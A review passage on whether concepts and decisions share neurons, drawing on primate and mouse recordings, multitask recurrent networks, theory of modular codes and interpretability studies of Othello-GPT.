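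The researchers compared the prefrontal cortex with two areas of the parietal cortex, the lateral intraparietal area (LIP) and the medial intraparietal area (MIP). The percentages are the average share of the variation in a neuron's firing that each category explained in the first 250 milliseconds after the second pattern appeared.

| Area | Remembered category | Visible category | Match signal |
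|---|---|---|---|
| LIP | 11.4% | 4.0% | Later than in prefrontal cortex |
| Prefrontal cortex | 4.0% | 1.1% | Earliest |
| MIP | 2.3% | 0.3% (not significant) | Mostly reflects the movement |

In MIP, neurons that fired more for matches were equally active before the lever release on match and nonmatch trials. Their match signal also came earlier when the monkey reacted faster. In the prefrontal cortex, such neurons were more active before a release that reported a match than before one that ended a nonmatch trial. Zhou and colleagues conclude that LIP mainly evaluates the patterns, the prefrontal cortex leads the decision, and MIP prepares the movement. These roles differ in degree, since match signals and the remembered category appeared in all three areas.

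LIP and the prefrontal cortex both represented the remembered and visible categories together, but combined them differently. The researchers trained a classifier to read the visible category when the remembered one was of the first kind, then tested it when the remembered one was of the second kind. Its accuracy was 77% in LIP, as expected if the two signals largely add, but 54% in the prefrontal cortex, which was not reliably better than guessing.

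The nonlinear prefrontal neurons were also more closely related to the monkeys' behavior. When a monkey wrongly held the lever on a matching trial, these neurons tended to respond differently than on correct trials. On a scale where 0.5 means no relationship, they scored 0.60, compared with 0.53 for neurons that carried only the match signal. The neurons that looked like pure decision neurons were therefore a worse guide to the monkey's decision than neurons that also represented the categories.

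### Random mixtures or types of neuron

Each mixed neuron might respond to its own arbitrary combination of variables, or mixed neurons might fall into types whose members respond similarly.

Raposo, Kaufman and Churchland (2014) argued for the first in *A category-free neural population supports evolving demands during decision-making*. According to Vaccari and colleagues, rats judged the rate of flashes, clicks or both, and reported it by choosing one of two ports. Neurons in the parietal cortex seldom responded only to the choice or only to the type of stimulus, but a linear classifier could still easily decode the population's activity. This is useful because a later circuit can get the information it needs from almost any group of neurons, without precise wiring.

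Hirokawa and colleagues (2019) reached the opposite conclusion in *Frontal cortex neuron types categorically encode single decision variables*. Leite, Adeli and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating theories of neural information integration during visual search*, summarise the idea that neurons represent quantities a task needs, such as the expected value of an action, instead of arbitrary mixtures.

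Whether individual neurons are pure, responding to only one variable, or mixed does not settle this dispute. A population containing only c + d and c − d neurons would have two distinct types, both completely mixed, while a smooth spread of random mixtures would include a few neurons that happen to be pure. Vaccari and colleagues add that a seemingly pure neuron may be a mixed one that nobody has tested enough.

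A clustering test can settle whether neurons come in distinct types. The researcher first fits each neuron's activity as a weighted sum of the task variables. The weights place the neuron at a point in a space with one axis per variable, and if neurons come in types, the points form clumps. One version of the test measures the angle from each point to its nearest neighbour, as seen from the origin. For example, the average angle would be about 5 degrees for 36 neurons scattered at random around a circle, but it might be 1 degree or less if they belonged to four tight types.

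The comparison needs simulated neurons with the same overall spread as the real ones. If most neurons respond strongly to category and weakly to choice, their points crowd along one axis even if the neurons have no distinct types. A clustering algorithm will divide even a smooth cloud of points into groups. Reinert and colleagues found groups of neurons dominated by category, licking or reward, and others with particular combinations, but this is only the first step of the test.

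The broadest evidence comes from *Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional*, in which Posani, Wang and colleagues analysed more than 14,000 units from 43 regions of the mouse cortex, all recorded during the same decision task. Earlier studies had used different animals, regions and tasks, which made their conflicting results hard to compare. Within a region, responses formed clusters only in primary sensory areas, such as the primary visual cortex, where the clustering was weak, and responses in other areas were highly varied. In a preprint of the same study, Posani and Wang (2024) also report that a measure of how many ways a linear classifier can split the task conditions was near its maximum in all regions.

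The study appeared in *Nature* in 2026. According to *Upending Decades of Debate, Scientists Discover Most Neurons are Jacks-of-All-Trades*, from Columbia's Zuckerman Institute, the researchers could also identify a neuron's brain module from its responses with surprising accuracy. Stefano Fusi, one of the senior researchers, rejected the idea that the brain is a machine in which every gear has one exact purpose, and called specialised neurons "the exceptions". The cortex therefore has large-scale divisions of labour, with mixed neurons inside most of them.

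A 2025 study of mouse visual areas, *Deciphering neuronal variability across states reveals dynamic sensory encoding*, found a similar trend over a shorter range. The share of units best predicted by stimulus features fell from 39.6% in the primary visual cortex to 21.3% in the highest area examined, while the share affected by both the stimulus and the animal's behaviour rose from 7.7% to 18.6%.

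This favours random mixing over distinct types across most of the mouse cortex, though the evidence comes from only one task. Testing more tasks would probably show that some apparent specialists are generalists, but it could also reveal types that a single task cannot tell apart. Other parts of the brain may be organised differently. Leite and colleagues sorted 113 neurons from the superior colliculus, a structure below the cortex that controls eye movements, while monkeys searched for a target. Only 4 fitted arbitrary mixing, while 25 were specialised, 13 carried a decision variable and 13 changed what they represented during the trial. The other 58 fitted none of these categories, and the sorting rules were tuned by eye, so the proportions are tentative.

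### Choice signals that do not follow the stimulus

If a neuron helps an animal judge a stimulus, one might expect its choice signal to agree with its stimulus signal. For example, a neuron that fires more for rightward motion would also fire more when the animal judges unclear motion to be rightward. Neuroscientists measure this with *choice probability*. Given two random trials with the same stimulus but different choices, it is the chance that the neuron fires more on the trial where the animal chooses the stimulus that neuron fires more for. A value of 0.5 means no relationship between firing and choice.

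Zaidel, DeAngelis and Angelaki (2017), in *Decoupled choice-driven and stimulus-related activity in parietal neurons*, found a flaw in choice probability. A neuron might not respond to motion at all, but fire 10 spikes per second before a rightward choice and 5 before a leftward one. If a monkey chooses right on 90% of rightward trials and 10% of leftward trials, the neuron averages 9.5 spikes per second on rightward trials and 5.5 on leftward trials, so it appears to prefer rightward motion. Its choice probability is then bound to exceed 0.5, because the apparent preference came from the choices. In a simulation with unrelated stimulus and choice signals, the average choice probability was 0.63.

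Zaidel and colleagues instead estimated the two effects together. Monkeys felt or saw themselves moving forward, slightly to the left or right, and reported which. For each neuron, the researchers fitted:

firing rate = β₁ × heading + β₂ × choice + constant

Here heading is the true direction of movement, and choice is +1 for "right" and −1 for "left". They then measured how strongly firing was related to heading with choice held fixed, and how strongly it was related to choice with heading held fixed. The two effects could be separated because the monkeys made mistakes on difficult trials, so heading and choice sometimes disagreed.

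The researchers compared two areas whose neurons had seemed similar. Heading had the larger effect in the dorsal medial superior temporal area (MSTd), and choice had the larger effect in the ventral intraparietal area (VIP). Across the VIP population, a neuron's preferred heading did not predict its preferred choice. Some VIP neurons fired more for leftward headings and more for rightward choices. In one of them, the two effects nearly cancelled, so it seemed to respond to neither heading nor choice. The researchers also measured some neurons' responses to heading while the monkeys only kept their eyes still. These responses agreed with the estimated heading effects but, in VIP, not with the choice effects.

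Some VIP neurons therefore carry both heading and choice signals, in all combinations of sign, much like the units of Charlton and Goris. Zaidel and colleagues think the choice signals probably arrive as feedback from areas that have already made the decision. Their analysis separates heading from choice, but it does not separate choice from the movement the animal makes to report it.

Choice signals reach even the primary visual cortex. Yiling, Klon-Lipok and Singer (2023), in *Joint encoding of stimulus and decision in monkey primary visual cortex*, had two monkeys push a lever forward if two pictures matched and backward if they did not. Activity in this area revealed which picture was on the screen, and it began to predict the monkeys' choice 157 milliseconds after the second picture appeared, well before they responded.

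To rule out that the activity merely reflected whether the pictures matched, the researchers trained classifiers on correct trials and tested them on errors, where the choice is the opposite of the right answer. The classifiers identified the true relation only 44% and 46% of the time in the two monkeys, so they identified the choice 56% and 54% of the time, which shows a real but weak choice signal.

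### What silencing neurons adds

Zaidel and colleagues note that choice signals are stronger in VIP than in MSTd, yet earlier experiments found that silencing MSTd made monkeys worse at judging their heading, while silencing VIP did not. Correlation alone would have suggested that VIP was more important for the judgement. Yiling and colleagues cite experiments in which silencing the sensory cortex of rodents after it had processed the stimulus did not impair their judgements, so the late choice signals there seem unnecessary for the choice.

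These experiments cannot show whether concepts and decisions need the same neurons. Silencing an area affects its category, choice and mixed neurons alike. As Zhou and colleagues point out, researchers usually choose which cells to silence by anatomy or genetics, not by what the cells respond to. An area may also matter even if silencing it has no effect, because other areas can take over.

Zhou and colleagues therefore simulated their experiment by training 50 artificial networks on the matching task. Each network had 100 neurons in two equal modules with sparse connections between them. One module received the motion, like LIP, and the other controlled the response, like the prefrontal cortex. In the 41 networks that learned the task, as in the recordings, the first module represented the categories more strongly, while the second represented matches more strongly and mixed the categories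 less additively.

The researchers then ranked the neurons in the second module by how nonlinearly they combined the two categories, and silenced either the top or the bottom half. Silencing the more nonlinear half always did more damage, even when the researchers spared neurons that connected directly to the output. The two halves had similar average activity, but the more nonlinear neurons also represented every variable more strongly and had stronger connections to the rest of the network, so silencing them might do more damage even if the nonlinear mixing itself is not essential. Silencing neurons that differ only in how they mix the categories would be a better test.

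The researchers also weakened the feedback from the second module to the first. This significantly changed the match signal in the first module in 17 of the 41 networks, which supports the idea that, at least in some networks, an area can carry a decision that was computed in another area.

The division of labour depended on how the two modules were wired together. Zhou and colleagues tried several ways of wiring them and kept one that consistently gave the modules different roles. When they restricted the connections between modules too severely, a network could solve the whole task inside one module.

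## Recurrent networks trained on laboratory tasks

Zhou and colleagues gave their simulated network two modules and had to choose the wiring between them carefully to get a division of labour. Other researchers have trained networks without built-in modules on similar tasks to find out when training alone produces such a division. Most of these networks are *recurrent*, meaning that each neuron's activity feeds back into the network at the next moment, so the network can retain information about a stimulus or accumulate evidence before it responds.

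### Twenty tasks in one network

In 2019, Guangyu Robert Yang and colleagues trained a network of 256 recurrent neurons on 20 tasks adapted from animal experiments. Stimuli are directions on a circle and arrive through two input channels that represent different senses or features. Other inputs identify the task and signal when to respond. The network answers by activating output neurons for one direction. It should respond towards the stimulus in the "Go" task, in the opposite direction in "Anti", and towards the stronger of two stimuli in the first channel in "DM1".

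To find out which neurons take part in which task, the researchers defined *task variance*. For neuron i and task A:

TV_i(A) = average over time of the variance of r_i(j, t) across stimuli j

Here r_i(j, t) is the neuron's activity at time t when the network receives stimulus j, with random noise switched off. A neuron that is equally active for every stimulus has a task variance of zero. Yang and colleagues divided each neuron's 20 task variances by the largest and grouped neurons with similar profiles. They found about 15 clusters, each made up of neurons whose activity varied mainly in a particular subset of the tasks.

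They then removed one cluster at a time by cutting its neurons' outgoing connections. One cluster was specialised for the Anti tasks, and two others were each specialised for choosing the stronger stimulus in one channel. Another was used both to compare simultaneous stimuli and to compare a stimulus with a remembered one. The clusters therefore seem to correspond to operations used in several tasks, rather than to single tasks.

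In two of the tasks, the network had to compare stimuli in one channel and ignore the other. Some neurons were active mainly when the first channel mattered, some mainly when the second did, and a third group was active in both cases. Without the neurons for the first channel, the network failed the task that depended on that channel but still performed the others. Without the third group, it did worse on every task that required choosing the stronger stimulus.

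This comes fairly close to separating a concept from a decision, since the channel-specific neurons process the evidence and pass it to the shared group, which Yang and colleagues consider critical for the decision. But the separation is incomplete, because the shared group also receives both channels directly and all three groups connect to the output.

Task variance cannot distinguish a concept from a decision. In the Anti task, a stimulus at 90° always requires a response at 270°, so a neuron that tracks the stimulus and one that tracks the response can have the same task variance. Comparing tasks would help distinguish them, because a neuron that prefers stimuli at 90° in both Go and Anti tracks the stimulus, while one whose preferred stimulus moves from 90° in Go to 270° in Anti tracks the response. Yang and colleagues released their trained networks, so this test would be easy to run.

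They did find a cluster of neurons whose activity varied while the network was responding but not while the stimulus was first present. They presume these neurons generate the response. The neurons may be decision neurons, or they may only carry out a choice that other neurons have already made.

### When clusters appear

Yang and colleagues trained 256 networks with different settings and found that the nonlinear function inside each neuron had the largest effect on the number of clusters. More than 80% of the networks that used softplus or ReLU, which never go below zero and have no upper limit, had over five clusters. The tanh function levels off at −1 and 1. About 80% of the networks that used tanh, or a version that replaces its negative values with zero, had only two clusters, the minimum the clustering method allowed. Penalties on activity or connection weights had much less effect.

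Non-negative activity is therefore not enough to produce clusters, since the cut-off version of tanh is never negative either. However, the comparison is incomplete because no ordinary recurrent network with either form of tanh learned all 20 tasks. The results for those functions come only from networks with gates that control how fast each neuron's activity changes.

The order of training also mattered. When the network learned the tasks one after another, using a method that protects connections important for earlier tasks, most neurons took part about equally in the two tasks that require ignoring a channel. Recordings from monkeys performing similar tasks showed the same broad mixing. Yang and colleagues suggest that adult brains give up some specialisation to keep old skills, although sequential training is only one possible reason the network resembles the monkey recordings.

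Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024), in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, refined the measurement by computing variance separately for each period of a task, such as seeing the stimulus or remembering it. In networks whose activity could not go below zero, they found clusters of neurons for recurring operations, and removing a cluster impaired the tasks that use its operation. Measuring each period separately distinguishes the stages of a task, but a neuron that varies during the response period could still be tracking the stimulus.

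### Separate tasks that share neurons

A network without clusters could still keep its tasks apart along different directions. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, tested this on networks trained on 11 of these tasks. They compared Anti with DM1, using the *fractional task variance*:

FTV = (TV(Anti) − TV(DM1)) / (TV(Anti) + TV(DM1))

A neuron whose activity varies only in Anti has an FTV of 1, and one whose activity varies only in DM1 has an FTV of −1. By this measure, 74% of neurons in a softplus network specialised in one of the two tasks, compared with 30% in a tanh network.

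Saha and colleagues then looked for a *double dissociation*, in which one cut impairs only Anti and another impairs only DM1. They trained a transformation of the network's activity that gives each task its own set of directions, each containing enough information to perform that task. They tested each set by holding its directions at zero throughout and scoring the effect, with a higher score when it damaged the intended task more and the other task less.

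| How the activity is divided | Softplus network | Tanh network |
|---|---|---|
| By neuron, ranked by FTV | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| By directions at right angles | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| By directions at any suitable angle | 0.70 | 0.47 |

In the tanh network, even the best assignment of whole neurons found by search reached only 0.08, so the two tasks share neurons. Removing directions separated the tasks much better. Counting specialised neurons would not have revealed this separation, just as it would not reveal the separate directions for harm and refusal in the two-neuron example.

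The exact scores deserve less weight, because the search does not always find the best division. Directions at right angles are a special case of directions at any angle, so the best possible score in the last row can't be lower than the one above it, yet the score found drops from 0.73 to 0.70. Anti and DM1 are also an easy case, because Saha and colleagues chose them for having no computation in common. A decision usually depends on some concept, which could make the two harder to separate.

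*A tale of two lexica* describes a similar case of two tasks in vision. Dobs and colleagues (2022) trained one image network to recognise faces and another, with the same design, to recognise objects. Each did worse at the other's task, which suggests that the best features for faces and objects differ. They also found that a single network trained on both tasks separated faces from objects without being instructed to. But faces and objects are two kinds of image with their own labels, and each label is both what the network recognises and what it outputs, so the result does not show whether concepts separate from decisions.

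### Tasks that depend on context

*Modular representations emerge in neural networks trained to perform context-dependent tasks* (Johnston and Fusi, 2024) examines another possible reason for neurons to separate. In its example, a shopper wants ripe bananas for a snack now but less ripe ones for tomorrow. Let R be +1 for ripe and −1 for unripe, and let K be +1 for "now" and −1 for "tomorrow". The shopper should take the banana when R × K = +1. No weighted sum of R and K can make this choice, just as none could detect a match in the monkeys' matching task, and for the same reason. A network can solve the problem with "snack" neurons that are active only when K = +1 and "tomorrow" neurons that are active only when K = −1, because each group needs only one simple rule.

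To see when training produces such groups, Johnston and Fusi trained networks with one hidden layer and no recurrence. Each stimulus typically had three relevant yes/no features and four irrelevant ones, and appeared in one of two contexts. They varied the number of tasks per context and whether each feature had its own direction in the input or the features were already mixed nonlinearly.

| Input | Few tasks per context | Many tasks per context |
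|---|---|---|
| Each feature has its own direction | Separate neurons for each context | Separate neurons for each context |
| Features already mixed nonlinearly | No special separation by context | Shared neurons, separate directions |

When the input is already mixed, a later neuron can compute the right answer from it directly, so the network has less need to divide the problem. Adding tasks still encourages a division. With one task, splitting the stimuli by size might work as well as splitting them by context. Each added task rules out some alternatives like size, but splitting by context works for every task.

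The separation is a matter of degree, and in one comparison Johnston and Fusi counted a network as having separate neurons if more than 5% of its hidden neurons were active in only one context. They also found that separation speeds up learning new contexts related to old ones, whereas unstructured mixing speeds up learning unrelated ones. In the later version, *When and why modular representations emerge* (2026), they present context as one example of complex behaviour that can produce separate groups of neurons, still only if the input is low-dimensional.

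Recurrent networks trained on laboratory tasks separate one context from another. This separation does not show that concepts and decisions use different neurons, because a neuron for the "snack" context may respond to a banana's ripeness, to the decision to take the banana, or to both.

*Global remapping emerges as the mechanism for renewal of context-dependent behavior* describes a reinforcement-learning agent. Although the agent received the context as a separate input, none of its neurons represented context alone. Its neurons did change their responses between contexts. This is compatible with Johnston and Fusi's result, because a "snack" neuron that also responds to ripeness does not represent context alone either.

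Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, found that modules built into small networks specialised only when features of the environment were meaningfully separable, and mostly when resources such as neurons or connections were scarce. Their specialisation also changed over time, depending on when and how much information passed between them.

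### The cost of mixing two variables

Separate neurons can also save energy. Whittington and colleagues (2022), in *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, and Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, studied networks whose activity cannot be negative and whose training penalises large activities and weights. If a neuron tracks a variable that can fall below zero, its activity must include a constant that keeps it from going negative. That constant uses energy on every input, so the code that uses the least energy keeps the constants small.

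Whittington and colleagues showed that statistically independent variables get separate neurons in the cheapest code. Their result applies to a linear network that has to reproduce the variables exactly. Dorrell and colleagues found the precise condition for any set of inputs to such a network. First subtract each variable's average, and flip its sign if necessary so that its lowest value is no further from zero than its highest. In the cheapest code, each neuron then carries at most one variable if and only if, for every choice of weights w that combines two or more variables:

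(min Σ_j w_j s_j)² + Σ_{j≠k} w_j w_k ⟨s_j s_k⟩ > Σ_j (w_j min s_j)²

Here s_j is the value of variable j, "min" is the lowest value over all inputs, and ⟨ ⟩ is an average over inputs. The left side is large when the variables reach their lowest values together, because a mixed neuron then needs a large constant.

Suppose c measures how harmful a request looks and d measures how strongly a network leans towards refusing it. Each can be −1, 0 or 1. We can compare two codes:

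- **Separate:** n1 = c + 1 and n2 = d + 1.
- **Mixed:** n1 = (c + d)/√2 + b and n2 = (c − d)/√2 + b, where b is just large enough to prevent negative activity.

The two codes have the same total squared weights, and a later layer can recover c and d from either. They differ only in their average activity penalty, ⟨n1² + n2²⟩.

If all nine combinations of c and d are equally common, c + d can be as low as −2, so b has to be √2. If the four combinations in which both variables are at an extreme never occur, c + d and c − d go no lower than −1, so b can be 1/√2.

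| Combinations that occur | Cost of separate neurons | Cost of mixed neurons |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 3.33 | 5.33 |
| The five without the corners | 2.80 | 1.80 |

The two cases differ only in the joint range of the variables. The individual ranges are the same, and the correlation is zero in both. Dorrell and colleagues' condition gives the same answer for codes in general. With both weights equal to 1, the condition is 4 > 2 for the nine combinations, so it holds, and 1 > 2 for the five, so it fails.

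Of the nine combinations of harm and refusal, a well-behaved chatbot would probably lack only two, strongly refusing a harmless request and readily answering a very harmful one. If the other seven are equally common, c and d have an average product of 2/7. For the mixture c − d, the condition is then 1 − 4/7 > 2, which is false, so the most efficient code includes some mixed neurons. The missing combinations that stop an experimenter from distinguishing harm from refusal could therefore also make a network more likely to mix them. The same can happen when c and d are each either 0 or 1. Suppose the network never refuses a harmless request and the other three combinations are equally common. After subtracting the averages and flipping the sign of c, the condition for the mixture that corresponds to c − d is 1/9 − 2/9 > 2/9. This is also false, so the most efficient code again includes some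 mixed neurons.

### Testing the condition in trained networks

Dorrell and colleagues' theorem concerns linear networks, but they found the same pattern in nonlinear ones. They trained a network on images with a single lit pixel to report which region the pixel was in ("where") and its position within the region ("what"). The hidden neurons separated the two when training penalized activity and weights and activity could not be negative, but not without these constraints. Removing corner combinations of "what" and "where" from the training data made the neurons mix the two, while removing combinations along the diagonal did not.

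They also trained recurrent networks to report an agent's position and its distance and direction from a reward. When the reward was always in one of two fixed places, individual neurons encoded both position and reward. When it was placed at random in some of the rooms, separate neurons encoded each, even though position and reward were still correlated. Similarly, in animal recordings, neurons that track position responded to rewards in one experiment but not in another.

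In both experiments, the separated variables are two facts about the input that the network reports, and neither is a choice that depends on the other. The theory could also cover decisions, but the linear theory requires a network to reproduce every concept behind a decision, and a network can decide without doing so. Dorrell and colleagues also point out that requiring exact reproduction makes very rare combinations of variables matter as much as common ones, and that a network allowed some error ignores the rarest.

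Their results also complicate measuring how mixed neurons are. They trained a network to track three objects whose positions were correlated, and each neuron tracked only one object. An experimenter who knew about only two of the objects would conclude that the neurons tracking the third were mixed. Similarly, a neuron that seems to carry both harm and refusal might be tracking a third variable, such as the tone of the request.

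### Closer to concepts and decisions

Few studies of recurrent networks trained on laboratory tasks have directly compared concept neurons with decision neurons. *Emergence of hybrid computational dynamics through reinforcement learning* (2025) sorted the neurons of networks trained on a two-context task into four groups: active throughout, selective for positive evidence, selective for negative evidence, and silent. In such a task, the sign of the relevant evidence normally determines the correct choice, so a neuron selective for positive evidence could be tracking either the evidence or the choice. Distinguishing the two would require trials on which the network makes errors, or a rule that reverses the response.

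Economic choice tasks could also be used to test for sharing, because the value of an option differs from the decision to take it. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* trained recurrent networks on five such tasks and consistently found some neurons that were active in all tasks and others that specialised in one or two. However, the neurons were grouped by task variance, so the groups don't show whether value and choice share neurons.

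In *Shifts in attention drive context-dependent subspace encoding in anterior cingulate cortex*, recurrent networks had to respond to one of two senses depending on the context. When the two senses required different responses, the share of correct choices matched the share of trials on which a classifier could read the context from the hidden neurons. Both shares also rose together during training. This suggests that the decision depends on the concept of context, but the results would be the same if different neurons carried the decision and the context.

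Networks that model movement vary in how much they separate planning a movement from executing it. *Don't Cut Corners* (2024), an earlier version of Dorrell and colleagues' paper, uses the theory of ranges to explain why the directions for preparing a movement are only sometimes at right angles to those for producing it. Both sets of directions relate to decisions rather than concepts, since the network has presumably settled on a movement by the time it prepares one.

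The review *The geometry of cognition* (2026) describes a similar pattern in the premotor cortex during a task in which animals categorised vibrations. Category and time signals occupied distinct sets of directions, but individual neurons formed a continuum rather than clear groups. The review argues that recurrent networks can produce this combination within a single circuit, and that separate directions may reduce interference between categories and decisions even when they share neurons. Zhou and colleagues' simulation still tests more directly whether a decision needs neurons that also carry categories.

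## Board states and moves in networks that play games

Board games suit the study of concepts because a simple program can compute the true board position after every move, which researchers can then compare with what a network represents. The best-studied case is Othello-GPT, a small transformer (the kind of network behind most language models). In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained it to continue lists of moves from the game Othello.

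In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board. A legal move must trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the mover's discs, and the trapped discs change colour. Othello-GPT receives only the names of the squares played so far, not the board or the rules. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, it gave an illegal move as its top prediction for the next move only 0.01% of the time. Memorising games can't explain this accuracy, because the error rate was still 0.02% when the training games left out one of the four possible opening moves.

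Since the training moves were random, the best prediction gives every legal move the same probability. Othello-GPT's output is therefore closer to a list of the legal moves than to a player's choice, and "C0 is legal" is both a fact about the board and the network's answer. The concept and the decision are easier to distinguish if the concept is what each square contains and the score of each move is treated as the nearest thing to a decision.

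### Reading and editing the board

Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong for more than 20% of squares at every one of the network's layers. Probes with a hidden layer were wrong for only 1.7% at the network's best layer, compared with about 26% when applied to an untrained network. The trained network evidently represented the board, but in a form that seemed complicated.

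Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a simpler explanation, which is that the network represents whether a disc belongs to the player about to move rather than whether it is black or white. Let t be +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is, and let m be +1 for a disc of the player to move and −1 for an opponent's disc. A disc is black when t × m = +1. No weighted sum of t and m can compute this, for the same reason that none could detect a match in the monkeys' matching task. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" reached 99.6% accuracy, whereas those for the colours never exceeded 75%.

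The choice of labels would also affect a search for shared neurons. A neuron that tracks "D1 is mine" responds to black discs on one turn and white discs on the next. Someone who sorted neurons by disc colour would probably call it mixed or discard it.

To test whether the network uses its representation of the board, Li and colleagues changed the represented contents of one square and left the list of moves unchanged. They adjusted the network's activity in small steps until the probe's output matched the edited board, and repeated this at each layer from the middle of the network onwards. They then took the network's top N predictions, where N was the number of legal moves on the edited board, and counted the illegal moves included and the legal moves missed. The average was 0.12 errors over 1,000 positions, compared with 2.68 without the edit. The method also worked for boards that no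 legal game can reach, where the average was 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59 without the edit.

Nanda and colleagues got the same result by adding the direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" to the activity at each layer. Changing a disc's owner left an average of 0.10 errors in the predicted moves and erasing a disc left 0.02, compared with about 2.7 without an edit. This is strong evidence that the predicted moves depend on the represented board, because the edits changed them as the rules of Othello require. The researchers had to edit several layers, and they suggest this is because later layers can still use earlier information or may partly undo the edit.

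Li and colleagues also altered the squares one at a time and measured how much each change affected the network's top move. In the network trained on random games, the squares that mattered were almost exactly those that made the move legal. In a second network, trained on games between expert players, many other squares mattered too. This second network is closer to making a real choice, since experts pick among the legal moves. But the board was harder to read from this network, with error rates of at least 9.4%, perhaps because it was trained on only about 112,000 games.

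The network's representation of the board does not account for every prediction. Nanda and colleagues compared the earliest layer at which a probe could read the whole board with the earliest layer at which the top predictions were all legal. From about the middle of the game, the predictions sometimes became legal at an earlier layer than the board became readable, and this was more common towards the end. It still happened when the probe had to read only 90% of the board, or only the squares that made each move legal. Late in the game most empty squares are legal moves, so the network may be able to use a cruder cue, such as whether a square is empty. Yet editing the represented board in the second half of the game still changed the predictions correctly, with an average of 0.11 errors against a baseline of 1.99. The network therefore seems to have more than one way to predict moves, including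 at least one that bypasses the full board, like a side channel in a concept bottleneck model.

### Neurons that turn a pattern into a move

At each position in the list of moves, a transformer keeps a running list of numbers called the *residual stream*, which in Othello-GPT has 512 entries. Each layer reads the stream and adds its results to it. For a single neuron in one of these layers:

activity: a = f(w_in · x + b)

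addition to the stream: a × w_out

direct change in the score of move m: a × (u_m · w_out)

Here x is the stream, w_in and w_out are the neuron's input and output weights, b is a constant, f is a nonlinear function, and u_m contains the weights that the network's last step uses to score move m. Researchers can compare w_in with the probe's directions to find which squares make the neuron active, and compare w_out with u_m to find which moves the neuron promotes.

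Neuron 1393 in layer 5 is a well-known example (the layers run from 0 to 7). It responds to a diagonal on which C0 is empty, D1 holds an opponent's disc and E2 holds a disc of the player to move. That pattern makes C0 legal, because a disc there would trap D1. With invented numbers, the neuron works like this:

1. Earlier layers have added the directions for "C0 is empty", "D1 is theirs" and "E2 is mine" to the stream.
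2. The neuron's input weights match all three directions. Suppose that each adds 1 to the sum and that b is −2. The total is 1 when the pattern is complete and 0 when one part is missing.
3. The active neuron adds its output weights to the stream.
4. The last step of the network turns this addition into a higher score for C0.

Nearly all of the real neuron's highest activity occurs when the pattern is present, but the neuron stays inactive in many positions that contain the pattern. Its output weights also slightly raise the score of D1, which makes little sense because D1 is occupied.

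Suppose C0 is legal because of a different line, such as a row. The correct output for C0 is the same, but neuron 1393 should be inactive. Its activity therefore follows the pattern when the move is held fixed, which makes it a concept neuron by the two-by-two test. (One cell of that test must be empty, because C0 cannot be illegal while the pattern is present.) But the neuron promotes a particular move, so someone who classified neurons by their output weights would call it a decision neuron. Both descriptions are right, because the two-by-two test classifies the neuron by what activates it and the other method classifies it by its effect on the output.

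Output weights can also make a decision neuron look like a concept neuron. Some layer 4 neurons seemed to represent that a square was empty, because their output weights resembled the probe's direction for "empty". But the weights were even closer to the direction for scoring a move to that square, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to 0.9, where 1 means the same direction. Only empty squares can be legal moves, so a probe trained to detect emptiness in a late layer can rely on the move's score instead.

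Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024), in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, looked for such neurons systematically. They listed 1,036 patterns that can make a move legal, or 15 to 18 for each square. They found 610 neurons, mostly in the second half of the network, that each detect a group of patterns for the same move with an F1 score above 0.99. A score that high requires a neuron to be active in nearly all positions that contain one of its patterns and in hardly any others. In layers 4 to 6, these neurons covered 75.2% of the patterns.

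Ablating pattern neurons in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of the move they promote by an average of 1.5 percentage points and barely changed the probabilities of other moves. Ablating those in layer 7 raised the probability of the move by 15 points. Lin and colleagues think the layer 7 neurons lower the scores of moves that are scored too high, since every legal move should end up with the same probability. Two neurons can therefore respond to similar patterns but push the same move in opposite directions, and counting what neurons respond to would not reveal this difference.

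### Testing the rules

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) extended this work by fitting a decision tree to each neuron. For each position, the tree predicts the neuron's activity from the answers to up to four yes/no questions, such as "is D1 theirs?" In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of the 2,048 neurons.

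The remaining neurons may not follow simple rules, but the limit of four questions excludes some that do. For example, a line with three trapped discs involves five squares. The count also depends on the 70% threshold, which is a convention.

To test the rules, Singh and colleagues chose, for each square, two patterns that make it a legal move, one along a diagonal and one along a row or column. They ablated the neurons whose trees responded to one of the patterns, then measured the move's probability in positions containing only that pattern and in positions containing only the other. The table shows the share of positions in which the probability fell below a given fraction of its original value, for the 48 squares away from the centre.

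| Probability fell below | Targeted pattern present | Other pattern present |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of the original | 34.4% | 7.9% |
| 5% | 23.9% | 4.0% |
| 1% | 7.7% | 0.8% |

The neurons thus matter mainly for the pattern their trees describe, not for every way of making the same move legal. The researchers left out the 12 squares near the centre after seeing weaker results there. With all 60 squares included, the figures in the last row are 5.8% and 1.5%, so the effect remains but is less specific.

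Even in the favourable cases, the move kept more than a tenth of its probability in about two thirds of positions. Other neurons must therefore contribute, and Singh and colleagues say they are missing some of the mechanisms. When they replaced whole sets of well-described neurons with the outputs of their trees, the network still predicted legal moves accurately. Removing the same neurons sharply reduced its accuracy, especially in layers 5 and 6.

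### One board or many local rules

On one view of Othello-GPT, the early layers compute the board and the later ones use it to find the legal moves. Lin and colleagues think the network does both jobs with a large collection of local rules. One neuron in layer 1, for instance, follows the rule that if A4 was just played, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 should be marked as the opponent's. This rule is often right, but it fails if the move to A4 left a disc on B4 or C4 uncaptured, so that it still belongs to the player now to move. The network's representation of the board is then wrong for a few layers, until other rules correct it.

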